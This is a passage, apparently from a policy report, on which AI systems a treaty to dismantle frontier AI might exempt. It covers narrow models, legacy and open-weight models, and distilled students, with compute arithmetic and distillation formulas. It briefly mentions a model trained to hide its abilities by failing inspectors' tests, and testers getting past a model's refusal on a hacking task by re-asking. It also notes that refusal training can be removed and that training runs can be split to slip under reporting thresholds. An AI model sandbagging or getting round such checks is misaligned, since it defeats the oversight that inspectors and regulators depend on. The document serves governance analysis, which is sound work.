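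Narrow training data is better evidence that a system is narrow, because a model trained without any language can't have a hidden ability to use it. Inspectors can partly check from the weights whether a model was trained on language. A typical chess network takes in the position of the pieces and returns a move, and nothing in the file corresponds to words. A language model needs a vocabulary of tokens, which inspectors can see. But this works only for systems far removed from language. A model trained entirely on computer code has also been trained on the millions of English comments and manuals that come with it.

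A rival government cares about whether a system's abilities are narrow, which is also the hardest thing to establish. Inspectors would have to show that the system can't do things it was never meant to do, and its owner could have trained it to hide its abilities by failing their tests.

### "Significant generality" in EU law

The EU's AI Act defines general-purpose models rather than narrow ones. A general-purpose model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of how its provider puts it on the market. Selling such a model as a medical assistant therefore doesn't make it narrow. Fine-tuning may not make it narrow either, since a model modified to be particularly good at one task can still have significant generality, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

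The European Commission decided that it couldn't list every task a general-purpose model should be able to do, so its 2025 guidelines use an indicative criterion instead. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That much compute is typical for training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The criterion includes language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission considers that no other type of output brings such a wide range of abilities.

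The guidelines then apply the criterion to eight kinds of specialised model, each trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. Models for chess or weather do not meet it because they generate neither language nor images from text. A model that transcribes speech meets the criterion because it produces text, but the Commission excludes it if transcription is all it does well. Conversely, the Commission counts a model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP as general-purpose if it does many different things well.

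A model's abilities therefore override its compute and type of output, as they should in a treaty too. But the guidelines don't specify how many tasks make a "wide range" or how well a model must do them. The Commission can leave this to case-by-case assessment, with the EU's Court of Justice as the final authority on what the Act means, but two rival states would need to agree on the tasks in advance. For example, they might exempt a model only if it fails a basic test in at least 18 of 20 unrelated fields.

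A more serious problem for dismantlement is that a system can be dangerous without being general. A model that could only design pathogens would not be general-purpose under the Act, but a rival would want it dismantled before almost any chatbot.

### Six hard cases

The table applies these ideas to six kinds of system. "Dangerous" here means that a rival government would have good reason to fear it.

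| System | Narrow in ability? | Dangerous? | What should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Yes | No | Its inputs and outputs |
| Driving model | Only if it wasn't built on a general model | Not if it can only drive | The model it was built on |
| Protein-structure predictor | Yes, though it has many uses in biology | Somewhat | A capability test in biology |
| Genome language model | Yes, though broad within biology | Possibly very | Compute spent on biological data, then a capability test |
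| Tool that finds software flaws | Sometimes | Yes | A capability test in hacking |
| Military targeting system | Usually | Yes, by design | Whether the agreement is meant to cover weapons |

A chess engine's network is narrow in all four senses, and inspectors can confirm most of this from the weights file. The method used to train it may be less narrow. DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning method to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, with separate weights for each. A chess engine's weights can safely be exempt, but a rule on research would have to cover the training method.

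Self-driving cars are among the MIRI draft's main examples of a safe application. Exempting them makes sense if the driving model was trained only on road footage. But in 2024 Waymo, Google's sister company, described EMMA, an experimental driving model built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. If the agreement exempted anything that drives a car, a company could keep a general model by teaching it to drive. The exemption should therefore depend on the model the developer started from.

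**Protein-structure predictor.** DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, which helps people develop drugs. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, warns that people could exploit tools of this kind to design pathogens or toxins, or to get dangerous sequences past screening. Predicting a shape is only one step in such work, so a predictor is probably less worrying than a model that proposes new proteins. But Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* notes that researchers have adapted AlphaFold 2 to predict which small mutations disrupt human proteins. An exemption for "structure prediction" could soon cover much more than its drafters intended.

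Genome language models learn from DNA much as a chatbot learns from text, and some can write new sequences. The Arc Institute's Evo 2, from 2025, has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9 trillion letters of DNA, so the usual formula gives roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. That is well above the European Commission's figure for general-purpose models, but Evo 2 would probably not count as one because its output isn't language. It would have been far above the reporting threshold for biology in the 2023 US executive order. The American test, which was based on danger in a particular field, is more useful for a dismantlement agreement than the EU's test of breadth.

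Some tools that find software flaws can only flag suspicious lines of code, while others are general models with added software. A tool's purpose doesn't help to classify it, because defenders and attackers look for the same flaws. The 2023 US executive order on AI included automated discovery and exploitation of flaws in its list of dangerous abilities, according to the think tank CNAS (2023). It also told the defence and homeland security departments to try out AI for finding and fixing flaws in critical government software (Federal Register, 2023). A treaty could exempt tools that find flaws but can't exploit them, although a skilled team could then exploit the flaws by hand. The treaty should cover tools that can break into a well-defended network, however narrow they are.

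**Military targeting system.** A model that picks out tanks in drone footage is narrow in all four senses, but it was built to help destroy targets. The parties have to decide whether their agreement is about weapons or about AI systems that could give one country a broad advantage. If it is about broad advantage, they should exempt the tank-detection model and leave it to other arms talks, since neither army is likely to give it up. That exemption should not extend to a system that reads intelligence reports and drafts battle plans, even though its owner may well call it a targeting system too, because it almost certainly contains a general language model.

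### When one field is dangerous enough

The US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", a thousand times lower than its general threshold, to address danger in that one field.

Epoch AI compared nearly a hundred biological models with this threshold, using data to about January 2024, and found one that clearly exceeded it. That model was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a Chinese protein model with 100 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, which works out to 6 × 10²³ FLOP. More than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Training compute for such models had been growing eight- to tenfold a year, so a model at a tenth of the threshold could have a successor above it about a year later.

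The word "primarily" left a gap in the rule. Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter language model for science, took more than 10²³ operations to train. Its training data included some of the same protein databases used for the specialist models, but most of it was ordinary text, so Epoch AI judged that the lower threshold probably didn't apply. Epoch AI estimated that a general model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could include all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences in its training data, and the data would still be mostly non-biological. Such a model might match or outperform smaller specialist models that the rule covered.

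Drafters could close this gap by counting only the compute spent on biological sequences. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so if 5 percent of the tokens in a 10²⁵ FLOP run are DNA or protein sequences, the biological part is 5 × 10²³ FLOP and the model is above the threshold. Adding ordinary text wouldn't reduce that figure. Inspectors would need reliable records of the training data to calculate it, which is a weakness when a rival state owns the model.

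Even with this repair, the threshold should determine only which biological models owners declare, and a capability test in biology should determine which ones they erase. Erasing every model above 10²³ FLOP would destroy tools for designing medicines along with tools for designing toxins. Most models in Epoch AI's data are free to download, so a government that erased its own copy would often achieve little.

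### Converting a narrow system into a general one

A system that is narrow when inspectors examine it may become general after more training, at a cost that varies enormously between systems. Paul Scharre of CNAS wrote in 2023 that people can often modify large general models for a few hundred dollars, including by training away their refusal to do dangerous tasks. At Heim and Koessler's estimated price for training, $300 buys about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which 16 unmonitored H100s could perform within a day. That much training may be enough to turn the medical assistant back into a general model. The owner of a chess engine would have to teach it nearly everything, because it has no knowledge of language to recover.

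A useful measure is the head start that a narrow system gives its owner toward a dangerous level of general ability. If reaching that level took 10²⁵ FLOP from scratch but only 10²⁴ FLOP starting from the narrow system, the head start would be 90 percent.

Head start = 1 − (compute needed from the narrow system ÷ compute needed from nothing)

The table uses invented figures, which experiments would have to replace.

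| Starting system | Further training needed (FLOP) | Head start |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 10²⁵ | 0% |
| Genome language model | 9 × 10²⁴ | 10% |
| Driving model built on a general model | 5 × 10²² | 99.5% |
| Medical assistant built on a general model | 10²¹ | 99.99% |

Existing legal tests would not separate these cases well. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects modifications to pass the EU's one-third threshold only in exceptional circumstances. If the medical assistant's original model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, and the conversion in the table uses a ten-thousandth of that. An exemption that lasted until the threshold was reached would still cover the assistant long after it had become general again.

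MIRI's limit on further training of existing models is 10²³ FLOP, whatever the size of the original. It would stop the owner of the chess engine or the genome model from completing the conversion, but the two systems built on general models could be converted within the limit. To deny these two an exemption, the agreement could exempt a system only if converting it would take more compute than its owner could use unobserved. If the agreement leaves 16 H100s unmonitored, the drafters might require that conversion take at least 10²⁴ FLOP.

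Training methods will eventually improve enough that somebody can train a dangerous general model from scratch with less than 10²⁴ FLOP. Every narrow system will then fail that test, including the chess engine. Destroying chess engines wouldn't help, since an owner could train the dangerous model without one. The agreement should therefore cover a narrow system on these grounds only if starting from it also saves a large share of the training compute, perhaps more than half.

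The head start is hard to measure because the owner's engineers might manage a conversion that inspectors couldn't. A simpler rule would handle most cases by refusing the exemption to any system derived from a covered general model. Inspectors could then reject the medical assistant and the driving model built on a general model without running any experiment. The rule would also deny the exemption to some harmless products whose developers had saved money by starting from a general model, and those developers would have to train replacements from scratch.

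Conversion can also happen within one field, where it may take less compute. Developers of biological models sometimes leave dangerous material out of the training data, as the Arc Institute did when it excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from Evo 2's. An owner could later train the model on that material. Viral proteins make up only about 2 percent of UniProtKB, a major protein database. If a protein model took 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train and its owner had left out a similar share, training on the missing data would take roughly 10²² FLOP, which the 16 unmonitored chips could do in about a week. Inspectors should therefore judge a biological model by what it could do after such training.

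### The Chemical Weapons Convention's purpose test

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 covers materials that are both useful and dangerous. Chlorine, for example, purifies drinking water but was also one of the main poison gases of the First World War. The treaty text reproduced by NTI defines toxic chemicals as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". This exemption applies only if the types and quantities of the chemicals fit those purposes, which include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons.

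The Convention also has three schedules of named chemicals, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors visit. Schedule 1 contains substances with few peaceful uses, such as the nerve agent sarin, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a First World War gas that factories now use in large amounts to make plastics. A chemical doesn't have to be on a schedule to be banned. As WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains, any chemical intended for use as a weapon counts as a chemical weapon. Novichok nerve agents were not on the schedules when they were used in an attack in Salisbury, England, in 2018. Member states added them the following year, but using them as weapons was already illegal.

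An AI agreement could copy this structure. A general rule would cover any system that its owner intends for a prohibited purpose, and schedules would name the kinds of system that owners have to declare. One entry might be "models that generate DNA or protein sequences and were trained on biological data using more than 10²³ FLOP". The general rule would apply to kinds of system that nobody had thought to list, and the parties could add to the schedules without rewriting the treaty.

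The purpose test is harder to transfer because it relies heavily on quantities. A laboratory may need a few grams of a nerve agent to test gas masks, but it doesn't need ten tonnes. A single copy of a model's weights is enough for either hospital use or an attack, so the number of copies is little evidence of what the owner intends.

The Convention's remaining condition is that the type must fit the purpose. For AI, the equivalent would be that a system's abilities must fit its declared use. A medical assistant needs to be able to discuss symptoms and drugs, but not to hack into a power company. If inspectors found that it could, it would lose the exemption even if no hospital had ever used it that way. Inspectors would therefore have to test what the system can do, and would use the owner's stated purpose only to judge which abilities are out of place.

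Inspectors would need a lot of access to apply the exemption. The owner would have to declare what each exempt system is for, where it runs and what data it was trained on. Inspectors would then have to test the system on tasks outside its field, without the app that normally restricts it. They would also need logs of what people ask it to do, which for a medical system means patients' records. The Convention has a confidentiality annex to protect what its inspectors learn, and an AI agreement would need something similar.

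One visit wouldn't be enough, because an owner can change what a system is for without altering the weights. A chemical plant that switches from pesticides to nerve agents usually has to change its equipment or its supplies, and inspectors may notice. But an owner could switch a flaw-finding tool from defence to attack by giving it a different target. Inspectors would have to return often and at short notice, or monitor the system all the time.

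The parties could exempt a system only if its owner lets inspectors test it. Hospitals and car makers would probably accept that. Armies would object most, and MIRI's draft already allows for less physical access by foreign inspectors at sensitive military sites. One compromise, similar to the one-tonne allowance for Schedule 1 chemicals, would let each country run uninspected military systems on a fixed total number of chips. Inspectors would still have to look for undeclared chips, but they wouldn't need to see the models. The chip limit would restrict how many copies of a forbidden model an army could run at once, but it couldn't stop the army from running one, because, as Barnett points out, a model that took 10,000 or more chips to train may need only a few to run.

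## Exempting older models and models already released

A government may want to keep a system simply because it is old. The agreement could allow this by setting a cut-off date and exempting legacy models, meaning models that existed before that date. It can't exempt all of them, because it is meant to remove existing models. Its drafters have to decide which ones are old, weak or widespread enough to exempt.

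### Reasons for an exemption

Barnett expects restraining AI to become more disruptive as AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and private life, and would therefore let people keep running the models they already have. Without this exemption, a bank that screens payments with a model from 2024 would have to replace it and test the replacement, even though the old model poses no threat.

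Older models are also better understood. Researchers, customers and criminals have spent years finding out what a 2023 model can do, while testers may have had a new one for only a few weeks. That experience is only partly reassuring, because these people were using the software tools of their time.

The parties have little choice but to exempt open-weight models that have already been released, because anyone can download them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that publishing a model's weights is irreversible. People can copy the weights, remove the safeguards and run the model on private computers that nobody monitors. A government could delete its copy in front of inspectors and then download another.

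### MIRI's cap on further training

The MIRI draft would ban new training above 10²⁴ FLOP, but developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that threshold by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues concluded that nobody could stop people from using these models, since developers had probably published the weights of many of them. But they thought preventing large modifications was feasible, so the draft permits the models' use and caps their further training.

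All further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training, even if the owner is resuming the original run. Each run may use up to 10²³ FLOP. The draft's usual reporting and approval rules apply above 10²² FLOP, and smaller runs need no permission.

At the cap, the owner of DeepSeek-V3 could train it on about 450 billion more tokens. That is 3 percent of its original training data, but far more than fine-tuning for a single skill usually takes. At Heim and Koessler's price, renting the chips would cost about $70,000.

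The cap is a fixed amount of compute, so it allows proportionally less change to larger models. It is 2.4 percent of the training compute that Epoch AI lists for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight Chinese model from November 2025, and 0.15 percent of Epoch's speculative figure for OpenAI's GPT-5. A fixed cap suits a treaty better than the EU's one-third rule, which allows more compute for modifying larger models.

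However, the cap applies to each run, and the draft has no rule for adding successive runs together. An owner could train one legacy model in a hundred runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, each too small to report, and use nine times the cap in total. This would take the 16 unmonitored H100s nearly two years. Inspectors might argue that the hundred runs were a single run, but it would be simpler to cap the total training compute a legacy model receives after the cut-off.

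Permission to keep using old models also depends on those models being safe. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think it was obvious that running any existing model could substantially advance work on superintelligence. If a catastrophically dangerous model existed, Barnett writes, inspectors would have to watch for forbidden uses or confirm that chips were running only approved models. A blanket exemption for existing models became harder to defend in April 2026, when two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had observed.

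### Choosing a cut-off

The parties could define an exempt legacy model by its date, its training compute, its capability or whether it appears on a list. The table shows how each rule would apply to three awkward cases.

| Cut-off | Model finished the day before | Model never released | Old model improved later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Exempt | Exempt if its owner can show when it was finished | Exempt unless changes reset its date |
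| Compute | Exempt only if below the threshold | Depends on the owner's records | Covered if further training takes it over the threshold |
| Capability | Depends on a test | Depends on a test, if the rival knows it exists | Covered if a new test finds it too capable |
| List of exempt models | Covered unless both sides list it | Covered unless both sides list it | Covered if the listing is for exact weights and they change |

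Exempting models finished before a certain date gives laboratories a reason to rush. If negotiators announce in March that the agreement will exempt every model finished by June, developers will hurry to finish models before then. The parties could prevent this by choosing a date before the talks became public. They could also use the date of a model's release, which can be checked because thousands of people outside the developer may hold copies that show when it came out. For an unreleased model, the owner could give a rival party a digital fingerprint of the file, which would prove that the file existed when the fingerprint was handed over without revealing the weights.

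Training compute is a poor way to pick out old models. Epoch AI lists GPT-4, from March 2023, at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and gives it 126 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, was trained with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scores 148. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would require owners to erase GPT-4 but let them keep the much more capable Kimi K2.5.

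A capability threshold is closer to what a rival cares about, and it makes a model's age irrelevant. But inspectors would have to test every old model that a state wanted to keep, and it is hard to prove that a model can't do something.

An AI agreement should list the models that a state may keep and cover all others. If it followed the Washington Naval Treaty and named only what must be dismantled, an owner could keep any model its rival had never heard of. Both sides could choose the permitted models by capability from those released before a past date. Such a list would also suit Barnett's proposal for chips that run only approved models.

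The EU AI Act gives older general-purpose models extra time to comply instead of a permanent exemption. Its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. By contrast, the Act's rules apply to most high-risk systems already in use only if their design changes significantly after a cut-off date.

A dismantlement agreement could use both ideas by, for example, giving hospitals and banks two years to replace a covered model, provided that nobody improved it in the meantime. But the EU gives extra time only to models already on the market. That condition would be dangerous in a treaty, because an owner might publish the weights of an unreleased model to qualify before the deadline, and no later agreement could recover them.

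The Chemical Weapons Convention has separate rules for old weapons, based on both age and condition. States can dispose of shells made before 1925 as toxic waste under their own laws. Shells made between 1925 and 1946 count as old only if they have deteriorated too much to use as weapons, and any that still work count as ordinary chemical weapons. The owner must still destroy the deteriorated shells but can ask for more time.

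This is a good template for a cut-off because it doesn't treat old weapons as harmless. But unlike shells, a file of weights doesn't corrode, so a model from 2023 will run just as well in 2043, probably on faster chips and with better software.

### How much an old model can improve

Developers often improve a model substantially after its first release. The Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking scores 145.6 on Epoch AI's index, and Kimi K2.6, released less than six months later, scores 151.6. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart. Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, went from 146.6 with GLM-5 to 149.9 with GLM-5.1 in eight weeks. The margins of error overlap for both the Kimi and GLM pairs, so the exact gains are uncertain. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models, lists the Kimi models from K2 to K2.6 at one trillion parameters, so Kimi's gains didn't come from making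 the model bigger.

MIRI's cap would probably have stopped part of this. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP more than K2 Thinking, which is 16 times the cap. DeepSeek also seems to have used several times the cap to turn V3 into the reasoning model R1. Making an old model better at nearly everything usually takes a large training run, which the cap would block.

The cap is much less effective against someone who wants one dangerous skill. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often undo this training easily. AISI encountered few refusals when it tested recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

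The cap does not limit gains from tools and surrounding software, like GPT-4 Turbo's jump in hacking ability with better scaffolding, because they leave the weights unchanged. Scher and colleagues accept that a new way of prompting could make an old AI perform much better on a critical test, and they ask the treaty's technical body to watch for this. In their commentary, they also propose banning research into better algorithms for running models, but their definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes prompting and anything else that doesn't change the weights. Even a strict research ban would have difficulty preventing these gains, since a user can discover a better prompt by accident.

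The cap doesn't limit longer reasoning either, though only models that can already reason at length benefit much from it. Epoch AI found that the top score on its index had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Reasoning models also improved in other ways over that period, so the 8-point difference is only a rough estimate of what reasoning adds. McFadyen and colleagues gave models more tokens to work with and found that the benefit varied by subject.

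An owner could therefore obey the cap and still end up with a more dangerous model than the one the parties exempted. The agreement could address this by making each exemption temporary. Inspectors would retest exempted models every year with the best tools then available, and a model that crossed the capability threshold would lose its exemption. This could work for a private model on guarded computers, but ending the exemption would have little effect on a model that anyone could download.

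### The level that anyone can download

Whatever they dismantle, both countries will keep at least the AI ability of the best open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from Artificial Analysis to measure how far this level trails the frontier. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

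Measuring the lag in days can understate the gap. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, 31 points above Kimi. Only 14 points separate Kimi from Ergo, although Ergo is almost three months further behind. Raschka points out that laboratories may also have reached these scores earlier with private models.

Other measurements give similar or somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, between January and May 2026. In hacking, AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It thought its tests slightly understated what the open-weight models could do. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a hacking lag of 6 to 7 months in October, using the newer GLM-5.3. The public level is therefore about three or four months behind in general ability and perhaps half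 a year behind in hacking.

### What the lag implies for the threshold

A capability threshold below the public level would make states erase models that they could immediately replace with public ones. This would inconvenience a company that had built products on its own model, but a rival would gain nothing. The threshold is useful only between the public level and the frontier, which on Raschka's figures for December 2026 means between 337 and 368 points. Most of the closed models in that range would be only a few months old. The agreement would also cover any secret model above the threshold, whatever its age.

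Drafters should compare models skill by skill. An exemption based on a general index would cover a private military model that scored below Kimi, even if that model were much better than any public model at breaking into networks.

If developers keep publishing weights, the useful range will also move up. If public models are four months behind closed ones, then four months after signing, the public will have a model as good as the best closed model on the day of signing. The INF Treaty gave the two sides three years to eliminate their missiles. On that schedule, the public could have a model better than any on the list long before the owners had to erase theirs. The parties would need to stop new releases above the threshold when they sign, and preferably during negotiations.

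Like other relative thresholds, a threshold at the public level would probably require the United States to give up more than China. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. In Epoch AI's figures from spring 2026, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher than Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max. Unless China secretly has stronger models, American negotiators would probably want something in return, such as limits on Chinese chips.

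The parties could exempt public models but still restrict how states use them. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar exemption for weapons that are hard to recover. A state doesn't have to declare chemical weapons that it dumped at sea before 1985 or buried on its own territory before 1977, but the buried ones are exempt only while they stay buried. An AI agreement could exempt downloaded copies on small computers until a state trains them further or runs them in a large data centre.

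Such a rule would limit how many copies of a model a state could run, but not its access to the model. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte. The 16 unmonitored H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, enough for one copy. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Artificial Analysis, would take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits per weight, which is slightly too big. But an owner could compress it further, or keep some of it in ordinary memory and run it more slowly.

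### If the public level becomes dangerous

All this assumes that the two governments can accept models that anyone can download. If each mainly fears that the other will gain an advantage, they can, because a public model is available to both. But if they fear what the model itself makes possible, equal access doesn't help, because both are still exposed to other states and to criminals, who can download the same file.

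The level of AI capability available to the public may not stay tolerable for long. If open-weight models match the April 2026 jumps in hacking ability 4 to 7 months later, they would have reached that level between August and November. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether they will. But in October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates.

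Barnett thinks it could be effectively impossible to stop people from using a dangerous model once it is public and can run on a small cluster. Removing the model from a list of exempt models would then have little practical effect. The governments could repair software flaws, control the materials for biological weapons and monitor large data centres, but they couldn't undo the release.

Washington and Beijing could, however, stop the level from rising further, because their own companies largely determine it. *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) describes the French company Mistral's Large 4 as the best model from outside the United States and China, but it scored below open-weight models from four Chinese companies. If both governments banned new releases above the current public level, developers elsewhere would need time to catch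 up before they could raise it, and the two governments could use that time to bring other countries into the agreement.

A ban on open-weight releases has to take effect before a dangerous model is released. Closed models will usually show a dangerous ability a few months before open-weight models have it, which gives some warning. But that is very little time for two rivals to reach an agreement, and a ban would require China to stop its companies from giving away the models that have won them users around the world.

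## Small models distilled from large ones

A government could agree to stop open-weight releases and list its flagship model for destruction, yet still keep much of that model's capabilities. In the months before inspectors arrive, its engineers could use the flagship to train a small model that falls below every threshold in the agreement. Companies already routinely distil their own large models in this way to get cheaper ones. Google makes its fast Gemini Flash models this way, as Toner explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026).

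### How a large model teaches a small one

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described the original method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). A small "student" model is trained to copy the probabilities that a large "teacher" model gives to possible answers. After the words "She closed the", a teacher might give "door" a probability of 0.90, "window" 0.09 and "book" 0.01. The student learns from these probabilities how plausible each word is, whereas an ordinary training text shows only the one word that was used.

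To make the unlikely options count for more, engineers soften the probabilities with a number called the temperature, T. If zᵢ is the network's raw score for option i, its softened probability is:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

At T = 1 these are the ordinary probabilities. At T = 2 the three words in the example get about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. Training then adjusts the student's weights to reduce this loss:

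Loss = α × T² × H(teacher softened, student softened) + (1 − α) × H(correct answer, student at T = 1)

H is the cross-entropy, H(a, b) = −Σ aᵢ log bᵢ, which for a given a is smallest when b matches it. The first term pulls the student towards the teacher and the second towards the correct answer, and α sets the balance between them. Softening weakens the first term's effect on the student's weights by a factor of about T², so the formula multiplies that term by T² to compensate. Hinton and colleagues got their best results when they put most of the emphasis on the first term.

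In one experiment, a large network trained to read handwritten digits made 67 errors on 10,000 test images. A small network made 146 errors when trained alone and 74 when it learned from the large one. When the small network learned from the large one without seeing any images of a 3, it still recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test, after a bias in its output was corrected. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" when it saw other digits. Deleting dangerous examples from a small model's training data may therefore not prevent it from learning the dangerous ability from a large model.

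Most distillation of language models today is simpler. Engineers give the teacher a large set of questions, keep its good answers and fine-tune the student to reproduce them word by word. The answers usually include the teacher's written reasoning. Each word carries less information than a full set of probabilities, but anyone who can buy access to the teacher can collect the text. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that matching probabilities isn't possible through a commercial service that hides them.

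A student trained only on good answers gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Engineers can correct this by letting the student attempt the questions itself while the teacher grades every token:

Penalty per token = log(student's probability ÷ teacher's probability)

If the student writes a word with probability 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.01, the penalty is log 50, or about 3.9. The penalty is zero if the two probabilities match. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter model. The teacher's grading took 1,800 chip-hours and raised the student's score on a mathematics contest from 55 to 74 percent. Reinforcement learning took ten times as many chip-hours and raised the score to 68 percent.

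Grading each token of the student's output requires the teacher's probabilities. An outsider can only prompt the teacher for a written assessment, a method that CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists among those Chinese companies use on American models. A state about to dismantle its own flagship model has the weights, so it can use every distillation method for as long as the model exists.

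### Why a compute threshold misses the student

Suppose the teacher writes 800,000 answers of about 10,000 tokens each, or 8 billion tokens in all, and engineers fine-tune a student of 7 billion parameters on them. The usual formula gives:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The run would use about a thirtieth of the 10²² FLOP at which the MIRI draft starts monitoring. The 16 H100s that the draft leaves unmonitored could finish it in about six hours at the speed the draft assumes. The computing would cost around $240 at Heim and Koessler's price. The example is realistic, since DeepSeek used about 800,000 answers to make its small models in January 2025. CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate that the set of worked answers used to train R1 itself contained 6.4 billion tokens.

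A teacher like R1 also needs compute to write the answers, about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP at two operations per token for each of the 37 billion parameters it uses at a time. This is more than training the student takes, but the total is still only a tenth of the monitoring threshold.

The calculation leaves out the student's initial training. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on that many tokens would take about 7.6 × 10²³ FLOP, over 2,000 times as much as the distillation. This is above MIRI's monitoring threshold but below the threshold for its ban. Monitoring this training would offer little protection, though, because Alibaba has published the weights and the owner can download a student that has already been trained.

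A much larger student trained on the same 8 billion tokens could also stay below the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP, which a run would reach only at about 200 billion parameters. With more data, a smaller student could reach the threshold. Interconnects estimates that two Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude models. Training a 7-billion-parameter student on those tokens would take between 6 × 10²¹ and 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, so only a run toward the upper end of that range would need reporting.

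### What a student keeps

DeepSeek's results from January 2025 are old but still a clear comparison, because the company trained smaller models of several sizes on the same answers from one large model. The scores are percentages from the company's R1 paper. AIME is a mathematics contest, GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
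|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | Undisclosed | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The 7-billion-parameter student easily beat GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship of the previous year, at contest mathematics and roughly matched it in science. This was partly because Alibaba had already trained the two smallest students, including this one, heavily on mathematics. Still, when DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model with large-scale reinforcement learning instead of a teacher's answers, the model scored only 47 percent on AIME, against 72.6 percent for the distilled model of the same size.

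Far fewer answers can be enough. In 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 1,000 questions, with reasoning written by a Google model. The run took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, the most that MIRI would leave unmonitored. The model's AIME score rose from 27 to 50 percent, and to 57 percent when they also made it reason for longer. The fine-tuning probably taught the model to use what it had already learned, since 1,000 questions can hardly teach much mathematics.

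Later work measured how quickly smaller models in general gain the abilities of larger ones. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) used scores for more than 5,000 open models on six tests and found that the size needed for an average score of 35 percent fell about tenfold in a year. Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University reached a similar figure in 2025. For each new model, they estimated how many parameters a reference model would need to match it, then divided that by the new model's actual size. The highest ratio doubled about every three and a half months, which is nearly an elevenfold increase a year.

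Neither figure measures the effect of distillation alone. Better data, new designs and ordinary compression also contributed, and Puri notes that developers may have trained models to do well on the tests. The best model in Puri's data scored only 52 percent, so 35 percent was well below the frontier.

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming chip costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the real lag might be longer, because small models may be tuned more closely to benchmarks. At that rate, an owner that lost its best model on the day the agreement took effect could match that model's test scores on a desktop computer a year later without violating the agreement.

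### What a student loses

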